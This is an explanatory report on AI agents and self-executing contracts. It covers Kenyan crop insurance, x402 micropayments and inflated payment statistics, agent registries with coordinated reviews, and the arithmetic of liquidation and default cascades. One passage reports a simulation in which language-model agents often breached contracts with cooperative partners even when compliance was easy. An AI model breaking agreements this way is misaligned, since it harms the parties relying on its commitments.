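# AI Agents, Machine-Executed Contracts and Economic Cascades

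## What is a machine-executed contract, and what does an AI agent do with one?

A machine-executed contract is an agreement that a computer can carry out by itself. The parties write its terms as a program, which moves money or other assets when a specified event occurs. Some insurers and cryptocurrency lenders already run such contracts. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for someone, with little or no step-by-step approval. Some agents can now hold money, bargain and sign agreements, and agents have begun to use machine-executed contracts too.

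The difficulty starts when many of these contracts depend on one another. A payment under one contract can meet the condition of a second, whose execution triggers a third. The resulting chain of payments, sales and orders, called a cascade, may run faster than people can follow. Researchers have learned about cascades mostly from theory, simulation and older automated markets, and rather little from AI agents.

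### A crop-insurance contract, step by step

Crop insurance in Kenya is a simple first example. *Spotlight on Kenya* (Njuguna, 2021) describes the product offered by Njuguna's employer, the microinsurance company ACRE Africa. A farmer with half an acre typically pays about $5 a season and receives about $50 if bad weather causes losses, just enough for new seed and fertiliser.

The farmer buys a bag of seed with a scratch card inside and activates the policy by phone, using the code on the card. The farmer's location, phone number, crop and insured sum then go into a program on a blockchain, a ledger of transactions with identical copies on many computers. The program creates the policy, and a text message confirms it.

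To define the condition for a payout, the policy divides the season into phases, such as germination and flowering, and sets weather criteria for each. Suppose, for illustration, that it promises a payout if less than 40 millimetres of rain falls during germination.

A program cannot observe rain, so it needs an oracle, a data source that supplies the contract with information about what has happened in the world. An oracle can be a sensor, a database or a person who types in an answer. The World Bank's *Disruptive innovations boost uptake of agriculture insurance solutions in Kenya* (2022) describes a combination of satellite and weather-station data for the Kenyan policies.

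If the oracle delivers a reading of 31 millimetres, the condition holds and the program executes by ordering the payout. Nobody files a claim or inspects the field. The last step is settlement, the transfer of money or assets that completes a payment. weADAPT's *Climate risk insurance based on blockchain technology in Kenya* describes a design in which the program connects to the mobile-money network M-PESA and the money arrives on the farmer's phone.

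In practice, Njuguna conceded in December 2021, payouts were not yet fully automatic. Someone still had to approve claims, and the insurer, the reinsurer and the regulator each had a separate system. By then the scheme had made 4,532 payouts worth about $3,400 in all, so the average payment was under a dollar. According to Center for Digital Future's *Smart Contract Climate Insurance in Kenya*, the pilot cut the average payout time by 64%, but ACRE processed only 40% of claims within a day of the trigger.

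A later pilot in Nairobi automated the payouts. It insured market traders against too much rain, rather than farmers against too little. Mercy Corps' *Reducing Climate Vulnerability through Insurance-Embedded MSME Loans in Kenya* (2026) describes how a lender attached rainfall cover to five-day loans for 203 traders during 2025. When satellite data showed rain above a set threshold, a program paid the lender and the trader owed less. Five days of extreme rain triggered payouts on 49 policies, about $690 in total, and all of them settled automatically. Settlement took one day, compared with 30 for conventional claims, and the designers had included that day so that all the oracle's data could arrive first. Two batched payouts cost less than a cent to process, compared with an estimated $21.70 by the older method.

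The money moved as RLUSD, which InsurTech Digital's *Blockchain Insurance Tackles Kenya's Climate Credit Crisis* identifies as a dollar-backed stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. Stablecoins matter here because a program on a blockchain can hold tokens but not banknotes, and most people would rather receive a token with a stable price than one whose price swings.

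### Smart contracts and computational contracts

The idea predates blockchains. In *Smart Contracts*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (1996) defined a smart contract as a set of promises in digital form, together with the protocols by which the parties perform them. His model was the vending machine, which takes coins, dispenses the product and change, and costs more to break into than its till contains. He proposed building similar contracts into any valuable property under digital control. He added that "No use of artificial intelligence is implied."

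The term "smart contract" has since narrowed and now usually means a program on a blockchain, such as the Nairobi insurance policy, that holds assets and moves them automatically when its conditions are met.

In *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (2016), Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who founded a software company, used the term computational contract for any agreement written in a language precise enough for a computer to execute. A smart contract is a special case that also runs by itself, most often on a blockchain such as Ethereum. Wolfram pointed out that people already write some contracts as small programs without using the term. A bond or an option amounts to a formula with a few "if" clauses, and insurers and tax offices routinely encode their rules in software.

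Wolfram also wanted contracts to depend on events in the outside world, such as whether a parcel stayed cold in transit, whether a person went to a certain place, or whether a secret leaked. Sensors can check some of these. For others, he suggested a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories. In his example, a buyer agrees to pay more for "Fancy Grade" fruit, which an expert can recognise from photographs but could hardly write down a rule for. So the parties train a neural network on photographs of fruit that did and did not make the grade, and the contract pays according to the network's output.

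This makes many more kinds of contract possible, but Wolfram acknowledged that it has drawbacks. The parties can normally read the code they sign, but nobody can work out which apples will pass by reading a neural network's millions of numerical weights. A dishonest grower could also search for photographs that fool the network, and Wolfram expected such weaknesses to be found and patched repeatedly, as in computer security. He thought a collection of independent classifiers would be harder to cheat than one.

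Cheating of roughly this kind is already common with much simpler inputs, and a contract that receives a false reading pays the wrong person even when it executes correctly. *The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 41 attacks in 2022 in which someone manipulated an oracle, costing lending and trading programs on blockchains $403.2 million.

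Wolfram has an interest in the outcome, since he sells the programming language he proposes as the foundation. In 2016 he acknowledged that it could represent a banana but had no useful way to represent "you", "should" or "eat". Language models have since offered another route because they can interpret ordinary English, though without the exactness Wolfram wanted.

### How code differs from paper

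If a customer does not pay under a paper contract, the supplier has to notice, decide whether the sum is worth pursuing, and perhaps go to court. Szabo called this reactive security and contrasted it with proactive security, such as a combination lock, which makes the breach itself difficult. A smart contract is also proactive. It typically takes custody of the money at the start, so the debtor cannot later refuse to pay. *The Agent Economy*, discussed below, treats the program as agreement, escrow agent and court in one. Szabo was more cautious, hoping to reduce the need for enforcement and keeping a role for human arbitrators.

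When a contract is enforced automatically, nobody has the chance to be lenient. Under an ordinary contract, a landlord can wait a week for the rent, and an insurer can pay a deserving claim that falls just outside the policy. In Nairobi, Mercy Corps found that all the surveyed borrowers who received no payout had also suffered from the rain. They weren't paid because no rainfall reading had crossed the threshold for their area while they held a policy. About 77% of them still managed to repay their loans, and 15% missed some payments. Insurers call this mismatch between losses and payouts basis risk. It can also benefit the policyholder, since a trader whose stall stayed dry on a day of extreme rain would still get the money. A claims adjuster could have corrected some of these cases. Kennedy Nganga, a co-founder of the firm that built the contract, considers removing the adjuster one of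 its benefits. He may well be right, because no insurer could afford to send one at these premiums.

Mistakes are also hard to undo. Duley and colleagues, writing for the Bank for International Settlements, imagine two people who sign a smart contract on the temperature in a given city on a given date. One of them bribes the oracle to report a figure below 10°C. Even if the other discovers the fraud immediately, they cannot correct the recorded temperature. If the contract makes daily payments for a year based on that reading, they cannot stop those either, unless they wrote a way to do so into the program before launching it. This rigidity comes from the blockchain rather than from code itself. A company that runs a computational contract on its own server can switch it off and refund the money, but its counterparty then has to trust the company.

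For cascades, the most important difference is that other programs can call the contract. A paper contract can refer to another paper contract, but a person has to read both and act. Programs on a blockchain have public interfaces, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes how developers join them into longer workflows, so that a lending program's output, for example, feeds a trading program. Neither program's author needs to have met the other or agreed to the connection. The Nairobi pilot had a short chain of this sort, in which a rainfall reading triggered an insurance payment, which then reduced a loan. The second step was still partly manual, because a credit officer noted the payment.

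### What an AI agent adds

None of the contracts described so far needs an AI agent. The crop policy compares a number with a limit, and will do the same next year. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment, reasons about its objectives and acts to achieve them, often using a large language model to plan. Algithami stresses that agents and such contracts fit together badly. A program on Ethereum always gives the same result for the same transaction and starting state, while an agent may act differently given the same input, and the ledger makes the result of its action permanent.

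An agent can choose its contracts. *The Agent Economy* (2026) gives the example of an agent that hires another agent to perform a computation. The hiring agent deposits the fee in a smart contract, which releases it after checking the other agent's cryptographic proof that the work is complete. The argument for using code is stronger here than between people, since nobody can take software to court. However, this works only for tasks whose completion a program can check, such as a calculation, and not for a marketing plan, because a proof can't show whether the plan is good.

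Agents can also negotiate. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, employees' agents traded the employees' real belongings with one another. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less.

AI agents can also write the agreement themselves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of language-model agents play a board game in which a player must give up a chip of the matching colour to cross a coloured square, and each player starts with chips the other needs. Before the first move, the agents could talk and agree who would supply the chips for which squares. In one version, a separate model turned the conversation into short structured data, both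 players had to accept it, and the game then transferred the chips automatically. In another, the agreement stayed in English, and a judge model reread the whole negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered a move. The structured data leaves nothing to interpret, whereas the judge can handle loose wording but may misinterpret it.

Agents have also presented contract designs outside the laboratory. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 post from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which an agent announced an escrow system for disputes between agents, with a vault for the money, arbitrators who stake collateral, and spending limits. The post shows that the idea is circulating, but it doesn't establish whether the system worked or whether a person was behind it.

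Finally, an agent can respond to events that nobody listed in advance. If a port closes, for example, it can look for another route or reopen the negotiation. Fixed code is weakest here because its programmers have to foresee every case. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract?* discusses the hope that AI will make precise drafting cheap enough for contracts to cover far more contingencies, but doubts that even cheap drafting could specify them all.

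*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this in a simulation. A customer agent and a supplier agent negotiate a catering contract in plain English, then operate under it for several weeks while prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing. When little was uncertain, the agents reached sound agreements. In one highly uncertain setting, only 3 of 9 pairings of models agreed on terms that benefited both sides, and a simple rule-based negotiator did better. The agents rarely added clauses for things going wrong unless a prompt told them to. Depending on the test, they breached contracts with cooperative partners in 16–90% of runs, sometimes when compliance would have been easy. Instructions or penalties against breach reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then earned noticeably less.

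The agents in that simulation were free to breach their contracts. The breach rates are a fair argument for pairing agents with self-executing code, which would have removed that choice. But the same agents wrote contracts with few provisions for what to do if something went wrong, and code would have executed those contracts as written. Once an agent signs a self-executing contract, it has very little of the wide discretion it had before.

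### The forecast of cascades

In *A World Run with Code*, a 2019 talk at a blockchain conference, Wolfram considered what would happen if contracts of this kind were everywhere. At the time, computers mostly carried out tasks that people had started. He expected them increasingly to deal with one another directly through computational contracts, so that establishing a fact about the world would quickly set off "cascades of computational contracts executing". He also expected these interactions to look random, which connects with his broader view that there is no shortcut for predicting what many programs will do.

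This is a forecast, and Wolfram gave no date or supporting data for it. He also did not estimate how long a typical cascade would be or say whether it would do harm. Many cascades would presumably be welcome. If a ship were delayed, for example, machine-executed contracts could rebook the trucks, notify the warehouse and adjust the insurance before anyone in the office had read about the delay.

One ingredient of an economic cascade already exists in crop insurance, where a single event can meet the conditions of many contracts at once. In November 2023, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) expected 66% of the policyholders in a scheme covering 5,500 farmers in Burkina Faso to receive a payout, averaging about $12 each. The chain of effects ended with the farmers. It would continue if a program held the insurer's reserves and sold investments to replenish them, and if other contracts depended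 on the price of those investments.

Wolfram's forecast raises two questions, one about stability and one about coordination. The first is whether a chain of contract executions would die out after a few steps or keep triggering more, and whether anyone could predict or stop it. The second is how agents would use the ability to bind themselves in code. It lets them make promises that other agents have reason to believe, but it is unclear whether they would use it to cooperate, or to collude and threaten.

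## How much of an economy of AI agents exists today?

The best measurements so far suggest that AI agents don't yet handle large sums of money, which makes both questions less urgent. Agents can pay for things, and public counters show more than a hundred million payments, but the average payment in the summer of 2026 was about five cents. When researchers traced the money, they found that most payments stayed within a group of linked wallets.

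### One purchase, step by step

Much of the evidence concerns x402, a protocol that lets software pay for things over the web. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, x402 began at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, and launched in May 2025. The Linux Foundation now oversees it.

Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast that costs one cent. It requests the forecast from a server, just as a browser requests a page. The server replies with the price, the address to send the money to, and the code 402, "Payment Required", which has long been part of the web's standards but which hardly anyone used.

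The agent then signs an authorization, a short message that gives the payer, recipient, amount and period of validity, and includes a one-time number to prevent reuse. The agent repeats its request with the authorization attached, and a third party called a facilitator checks it. The facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain from an address known as a relayer and pays the network's transaction fee. The smart contract behind the stablecoin, usually USDC, then moves one cent from the agent's wallet to the seller's, and the server delivers the forecast.

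Cards can't easily handle such small sums. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the payment company Stripe normally charges 2.9% plus 30 cents in the US, far more than the forecast itself costs. They also found that developers sometimes get the order of the steps wrong. In one project, the software saved the finished work even though the payment had failed.

A one-cent purchase is barely a contract, since the money and the forecast change hands almost at once. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that clearly is a contract. The client uses x402 to pay into the same kind of escrow as in the earlier example of one agent hiring another, and gets a refund if the job fails or expires.

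In either version, the blockchain records only the transfers. It doesn't show whether the seller delivered anything useful, or whether the payer was an AI agent, a simple script or a person.

### Where the money went

The headline figures for x402 suggest a busy economy. KPMG's *The next era of payments* lists 417,010 buyers and 161.32 million transactions worth $43.57 million in its overall statistics for February 2026. Visa reports roughly $15.0 million in what it calls adjusted volume, over 109.6 million transactions since the launch.

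Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied how much of this was trade between independent parties. They counted 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on Coinbase's blockchain, Base, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. A looser count on a second blockchain, Solana, added 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million.

Fake payments are harder to spot among AI agents than in other markets. Investigators of rigged trading look for accounts that trade around the clock, repeat the same amounts or get their money from a single source, but legitimate AI agents do all of these things. An agent that buys data at a tenth of a cent per request may make thousands of identical payments day and night. A company that runs agents for its customers will often fund all their wallets from one account.

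Ling and colleagues therefore tested whether the money ever left the wallets linked to the payer. They grouped wallets into clusters, mainly by whether their starting money came from the same funder. They did not count exchanges as shared funders, because exchanges fund many unrelated people. Then they traced the payments, the transfers that had funded the paying wallets, and those that later emptied the receiving addresses.

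| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: back to the same wallet, or around a cluster that no money left | 21.20% | 54.08% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: to another wallet in the same cluster, though some money left the cluster | 63.78% | 16.82% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: to a wallet outside any cluster linked to the payer | 15.02% | 29.09% | $12.8 million |

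Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within two seconds of each other. x402's busiest week, with 20.1 million transfers according to Cryptopolitan (2026), was in the same month.

The largest internal cluster had 337 paying wallets, each started with $40 or $50. They made 31.6 million payments to a single address, and 98.34% of the $415,765 it received went back to the original funder. Ling and colleagues do not call this fraud. A company with real customers might produce a similar pattern if it held their money and kept its internal accounts on the blockchain. But the payments would then be bookkeeping and should not be counted as millions of separate purchases. Even if every cluster with only one kind of evidence against it were genuine, 72% of all payments would still be fictitious or internal,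 compared with 85% in the main result.

The pattern of payments also matters for cascades. Ling and colleagues found almost no chains in which money flowed from A to B and on to C, as it would if agents regularly bought from one another. Each large operator had many wallets that paid one central address, different operators shared hardly any payers, and few payments flowed back. Honest shops and their customers would produce a similar pattern, so this doesn't prove that the payments were fake. But x402 payments form few of the long chains that Wolfram had in mind, although contracts can also affect one another without paying each other, such as through prices.

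### Why the estimate is so wide

Ling and colleagues could only narrow independent demand to between about $188,000 and $20.3 million. For the upper figure, they removed only the fictitious payments, which generously assumes that every internal payment reflected demand from real customers. For the lower figure, they counted only $187,861 of the $12.8 million in unattributed payments, the part that went to services advertised in Coinbase's public catalogue.

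The lower figure is probably too low, since a private service has no need to be listed. But the true figure could be even lower, because a buyer and a listed seller could belong to the same operator without any visible link. Blockchain records can't settle the matter because the necessary evidence, such as whether a server delivered data that somebody wanted, is on private computers.

The true figure may not lie midway between the high and low estimates. The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but they used only 811 distinct payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of the 624 had earned less than $4 each in total. Ling and colleagues also trained a statistical model on wallets that human reviewers had labelled, and it classed 88% of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured ones. They warn that this result may reflect the reviewers'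 assumptions about what a fake looks like.

Wallets in the fictitious and internal groups paid at nearly the same rate around the clock, while those that paid advertised services had a strong daily rhythm. The most believable payments therefore seem to follow people's waking hours, perhaps because the agents were working on requests from their users.

Public rankings order x402 services by their number of transactions, and some cryptocurrency projects cite those numbers to promote their tokens, which can give people a reason to make millions of pointless payments. Each payment costs its maker almost nothing because the money comes back and the facilitator pays the network fee. The operator of the 337 wallets spent a net $6,917 on its 31.6 million payments.

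The network fees are tiny as well. Ling and colleagues sampled 39 receipts and estimated that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for $355,583 in fees, or about a quarter of a cent each. The estimate is rough, with a range of $96,000 to $554,000, and a larger sample of 612 receipts gave $142,996. The daily number of payments had its largest sustained fall when the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, but some operators wound down their fleets in the same weeks, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

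*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, also concluded that most of x402's volume does not come from agents and that much of it is not commerce.

### Registered agents and their reputations

Another way to measure the economy is to count its agents. ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains. An agent's owner registers an identity for it, which can point to a file describing the agent's services. Anyone except the owner or operator can then leave feedback. The feedback is meant to let agents check an unfamiliar agent's record before doing business with it.

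Xiong and colleagues examined every agent registration on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 identities, but many were empty placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service, so roughly 12,000 agents might be offering services. On Base, where the researchers could match payments to particular agents, the median agent had received 70 cents and the average was $16.74.

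The feedback was no more reliable. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of it came with no evidence that the reviewer had ever paid the agent or given it a task. Xiong and colleagues traced the reviewers' wallets to their first funders and flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probably coordinated. A shared funder does not prove coordination, because unrelated customers of one wallet company can also have one. But even if some of those reviewers were honest, an agent that relied on these scores to choose its counterparties would be very easy to mislead. One top rating is enough to lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100, and posting it on Base costs about a quarter of a cent.

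Jin and colleagues covered more blockchains, and on 3 August 2026 they found 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains and 527,270 pieces of feedback. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but only 2% of the feedback, while Base had 11% of the identities and 79% of the feedback. They counted 40,591 identities on Base, about 10,000 fewer than Xiong and colleagues had found there in May. The counts may differ because Xiong and colleagues read the blockchains directly, while Jin and colleagues used a public index.

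Jin and colleagues also counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049. They call this an active market but did not test whether the buyers and sellers were independent. They found 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, or about five sellers for every buyer. Ling and colleagues, in a longer census, found four payers for every recipient. A few operators opening new addresses could explain this reversal more easily than tens of thousands of new businesses could.

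The study's best evidence of real activity comes from a sample of 605 wallets whose owners had registered agents that offer services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. Between January and August 2026, 445 of these wallets sent a total of 87,359 successful transactions. About 13,000 were trades on blockchain exchanges and 373 involved lending programs. So some of these wallets use the kinds of contract in which a cascade could occur, though the study gives no dollar amounts and can't show whether an AI model chose the trades.

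### Cards, banks and shops

Blockchains are only part of this economy. Hodge describes a protocol from Google for verifying that a user has authorized an agent's purchase, and another from OpenAI and Stripe for buying from merchants within a conversation with an AI assistant. Card companies are also building systems, but their figures are much vaguer than the blockchain data.

In December 2025, Visa reported "hundreds" of purchases by agents in controlled trials. It predicted that millions of consumers would use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, according to Small Business Trends' *Visa Leads Push for AI-Powered Shopping as Secure Transactions Take Off*. On 18 November 2026, with that season about to start, Visa was still recruiting companies for tests. It extended its Agentic Ready programme to more than 140 merchants and payment processors, including J.P. Morgan Payments,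 PayPal and Stripe. More than 175 card issuers in 45 markets had already joined.

Mastercard was more open about volume. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that chief executive Michael Miebach said the market was in its "early days" and the numbers were not yet significant on the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026. He added that purchases by agents were growing every week. The shopping platform Shopify already uses Mastercard's Agent Pay, which checks that the buyer has authorized the agent. Both companies hope to sell such services and have a reason to publicize large numbers, so the fact that neither did suggests that volume is still small.

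Several financial companies have also opened customers' accounts to agents. CoinGeek reported in June 2026 that the brokerage Robinhood lets customers connect their own agents and give those agents a separate account with limited funds. Coinbase lets a language model trade within limits that the user sets.

UK financial firms use AI widely but rarely let it make decisions entirely on its own. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75% of firms already used AI. About 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous.

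The counts of x402 payments and card purchases wouldn't include purchasing deals like the ones Walmart's agents negotiate with suppliers. The total value of what agents arrange could therefore be much larger than the value of what they pay for, but nobody seems to have measured it.

### Does a wallet make an agent independent?

Having a wallet does not make an AI agent autonomous, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3). Companies that sell wallets for agents often claim that it does, because the agent can then earn and spend without help. The survey argues that this claim confuses two meanings of the word. AI researchers call a system autonomous if it acts on what it perceives and learns rather than on fixed rules, while blockchain developers use the word for a program that nobody can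 tamper with or shut down.

A wallet lets an AI agent pay without asking a person to approve each transaction. It doesn't make the AI model more intelligent, and whoever runs the model's servers can still turn them off. Agents can also pay automatically without a blockchain, by using software to access ordinary financial systems. Allen and colleagues see one advantage in blockchains, which make it harder for anyone to block a payment or treat an agent's transactions differently from a person's. This advantage is limited, because the companies behind the main stablecoins can freeze tokens.

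This judgement is more convincing because it comes from people with little reason to play the technology down. IC3 receives funding from the blockchain industry, and one of the survey's two editors is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company. The survey does take seriously the possibility of future agents that nobody can switch off, but an agent would need far more than a wallet to reach that point.

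Automation may be enough to cause cascades. A person who switches off an agent in the morning can't undo the thousand payments it made overnight. But spending limits like those Robinhood and Coinbase offer cap the damage in advance.

### Agents and fixed programs

Any AI agents about to cause financial cascades would most likely be ones that invest. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) surveyed more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects with an AI label and examined ten prominent investment agents more closely. Only three actively traded pooled money. Two followed passive strategies, and the other five gave advice or simulated trades. Four of the ten had public wallets, but even for those, the researchers couldn't tell whether software or a person had started each trade.

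The agents managed small sums. At the end of November 2025, one of the passive agents managed about $6.9 million, and none of the other four with available figures managed more than $140,000. Investors had nevertheless valued the tokens of such projects at more than $3 billion at their peak. In a separate analysis of 11 agents' treasuries, Yu and colleagues found paper gains of over $30 million, while buyers of the agents' tokens had lost a total of $191.7 million. Developers of one leading agent framework told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

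Fixed programs handle much more money than AI agents do. Gong describes trading algorithms that turn market signals into orders, and blockchain bots that exploit price differences or sell off the collateral of borrowers in trouble. The oracle attacks of 2022 alone cost blockchain lending and trading programs about nine times the value of all the x402 payments in Ling and colleagues' census, including the fictitious ones.

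The census identified 5,587 relayer addresses that had submitted at least one payment of the type x402 uses. Over the same 280 days, those addresses sent $42.3 billion in USDC, nearly a thousand times the x402 total. Much of that money moved in large treasury transfers and in lending and trading through smart contracts. People presumably ordered some of those transfers, so the figure doesn't measure only what programs do by themselves. But it shows how much money already moves through automated systems with no AI agent involved, and in those systems a fall in prices can already set off one automatic sale after another.

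## How can one event set off a cascade of contracts?

The best-understood cascades start with loans secured by collateral. When a program sells one borrower's collateral, the sale can lower the price that other borrowers' loans depend on. Cascades can also spread without a fall in price, through unpaid debts, a wrong reading from an oracle, or orders in a supply chain.

### From one loan to the next

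Suppose ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, costs $2,000. A borrower deposits 10 ether with a lending program and borrows $15,000 in stablecoins. The program counts only part of the collateral's value, say 80%, to leave a margin for falling prices. Sadeghi and Feinstein (2026), in *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees*, explain that such programs measure a loan's safety by its health factor, the counted value of the collateral divided by the debt. Here it is $16,000 divided by $15,000, or about 1.07. If the health factor drops below 1, anyone may repay some of the debt and take collateral in return, plus a bonus.

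Now ether falls by 7%, to $1,860. An oracle passes the new price to the program, and the health factor drops to 0.99. On Aave, the largest lending program, an outsider could repay half the debt on a loan of this size and health, and the bonus for ether is about 5%, according to The Block's *The Liquidation Buffer*. So a bot repays $7,500 and receives ether worth $7,875. The borrower now has about 5.8 ether, a debt of $7,500 and a health factor of 1.14. The loan is safe again, but the borrower has lost $375.

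The bot now holds the ether collateral. It often has to sell it immediately because it paid with a flash loan, which it must repay within the same transaction. The sale lowers the price a little, the oracle reports the lower price, and loans that were just above the limit fall below it. Earlier research cited in *Automated Risk Management Mechanisms in DeFi Lending Protocols* (2025) found this weakness in blockchain lending markets.

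Lenders sold collateral long before blockchains existed, but a human lender can phone the borrower first and wait a day for more money. By one count that Sadeghi and Feinstein cite, bots act instantly on more than 70% of the loans that fall below the limit. To prevent this, a borrower has to watch the price at all hours and add collateral in time. The people who run the program can't easily help either. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, point out that changes to a program's rules often take effect only after a fixed delay, and that no central bank offers it emergency loans. *Mapping Microscopic and Systemic Risks in TradFi and DeFi* (2025), a literature review, argues that this lack of discretion can make contagion worse.

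The collateral is sold quickly because lenders lose money if its value falls below the debt before the sale. A lender who waits spares the borrower a forced sale, but risks a larger loss if the price keeps falling.

### How large does the chain become?

Two quantities determine how far the selling spreads. The price impact, k, is the relative fall in price caused by each dollar of forced selling. The forced-sale density, D, is the dollars of forced selling triggered per unit of relative price fall. Their product is the branching ratio, λ = k × D, which is how many dollars of further forced selling each dollar of forced selling sets off.

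Suppose $10 million of selling lowers the price by 1%, and each 1% fall forces another $4 million of sales. Then k is 0.01 divided by $10 million, or one billionth per dollar, and D is $4 million divided by 0.01, or $400 million. Their product, λ, is 0.4, which means each dollar of sales forces another 40 cents of sales.

Those 40 cents then force another 16 cents, and so on. If the initial forced sale is V, the total is T = V + λV + λ²V + ⋯. The terms after the first add up to λT, so T = V + λT, which gives T = V/(1−λ) as long as λ is below 1.

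| Forced selling, in $ millions | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial sale | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Second round | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Third round | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| Fourth round | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| All later rounds | 0.4 | 65.6 |
| Total | 16.7 | 100.0 |

In the right-hand column, each 1% fall in price forces $9 million of sales rather than $4 million. D is a little more than twice as large, but the total price fall is six times as large, at 10% rather than 1.7%.

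The total is also much more sensitive to λ when λ is high. Raising λ from 0.4 to 0.45 increases the total from $16.7 million to $18.2 million, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total to $200 million. Estimating the risk when λ is about 0.9 would therefore require very precise values of k and D.

When λ is exactly 1, every round of selling is as large as the one before. The initial $10 million sale forces another $10 million sale, and so on, so the formula gives no finite total. When λ is above 1, the rounds grow, and at 1.2 the tenth round alone would be about $52 million. In practice, the selling does end because the number of loans is limited. It stops when few borrowers remain near their limits, when enough buyers arrive, or when somebody halts trading. But knowing the size of the first sale then helps very little in predicting the final damage.

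### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds k and D fixed, but both change in a real crash. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) studied seven crashes in cryptocurrency futures between 2022 and 2025. These futures are bets on a price, often made with borrowed money, and the exchange forcibly closes a trader's position when the collateral runs short. In every crash, k on the exchange Binance rose to between 1.2 and 3.5 times its usual level. Buyers withdraw when prices are falling fast, so each further sale moves the price more. If k tripled in the first worked example, λ would rise from 0.4 to 1.2, and a chain that seemed certain to die out would start to grow.

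D also changes, because borrowers' limits are not spread evenly. A price can fall by 5% and force almost no sales, then fall by another 1% and reach the limits on a large cluster of loans. Once a program has sold the collateral for those loans, D drops again. Garcia Seuma found that k and D tended to move in opposite directions, which partly steadies their product.

Thin markets can also slow the selling. On 5 February 2026, a loan on Aave backed by $28.4 million of Aave's own token fell below its limit. The collateral was about 2.3% of all such tokens, more than buyers on the blockchain could absorb at once. The Block reports that liquidators took it in pieces of $500,000 to $1.5 million, until a trading firm took the rest in one $10.1 million transaction. The program allowed larger sales, but liquidators would presumably have lost money on them.

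The formula also leaves out time. A chain with λ at 0.9 ends at $100 million whether each round takes a second or a week. But a week gives bargain hunters time to arrive and borrowers time to add collateral, which lowers both k and D. Automation removes most of that time, so it can raise λ even when the contracts' terms stay the same.

These omissions make the formula a poor forecasting tool. If the model were right, crashes with a higher λ beforehand should have been amplified more. Garcia Seuma found no such relationship, although simulations showed that the test would have detected one about 96% of the time. For most of the crashes, D was estimated from the total size of open positions, so better data on borrowers' limits might improve the forecasts. The formula is still useful after a crash for working out how much of the selling the chain itself caused.

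### Debts that go unpaid

A cascade can spread through missed payments, even if no price falls. If one company fails to pay another, the second may be unable to pay a third. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) sets out the standard model of this process. In the model, each party pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it divides everything it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes each one.

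Take three companies, A, B and C. A owes B $100, B owes C $100, and C owes $50 to A and $50 to creditors outside the group. A expects $60 from its customers, while B and C have $10 each in cash. If everyone pays, each company ends up with $10 to spare. But A's customers pay only $20.

At first it looks as though A can pay $70, the $20 plus the $50 due from C. B would then have $80 to pass on, and C would have $90. But C owes $100, so A would get $45 from it instead of $50. A can therefore pay only $65, which leaves B with $75 and C with $85, and the calculation has to go around again. Each trip around the circle makes a smaller difference, and the payments settle at these amounts:

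| Company | Cash after the loss | Received from the others | Owed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $40 | $100 | $60 |
| B | $10 | $60 | $100 | $70 |
| C | $10 | $70 | $100 | $80 |

Every company now pays out exactly what it has. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments like this always exists and is unique under mild conditions. They also gave a method for calculating it.

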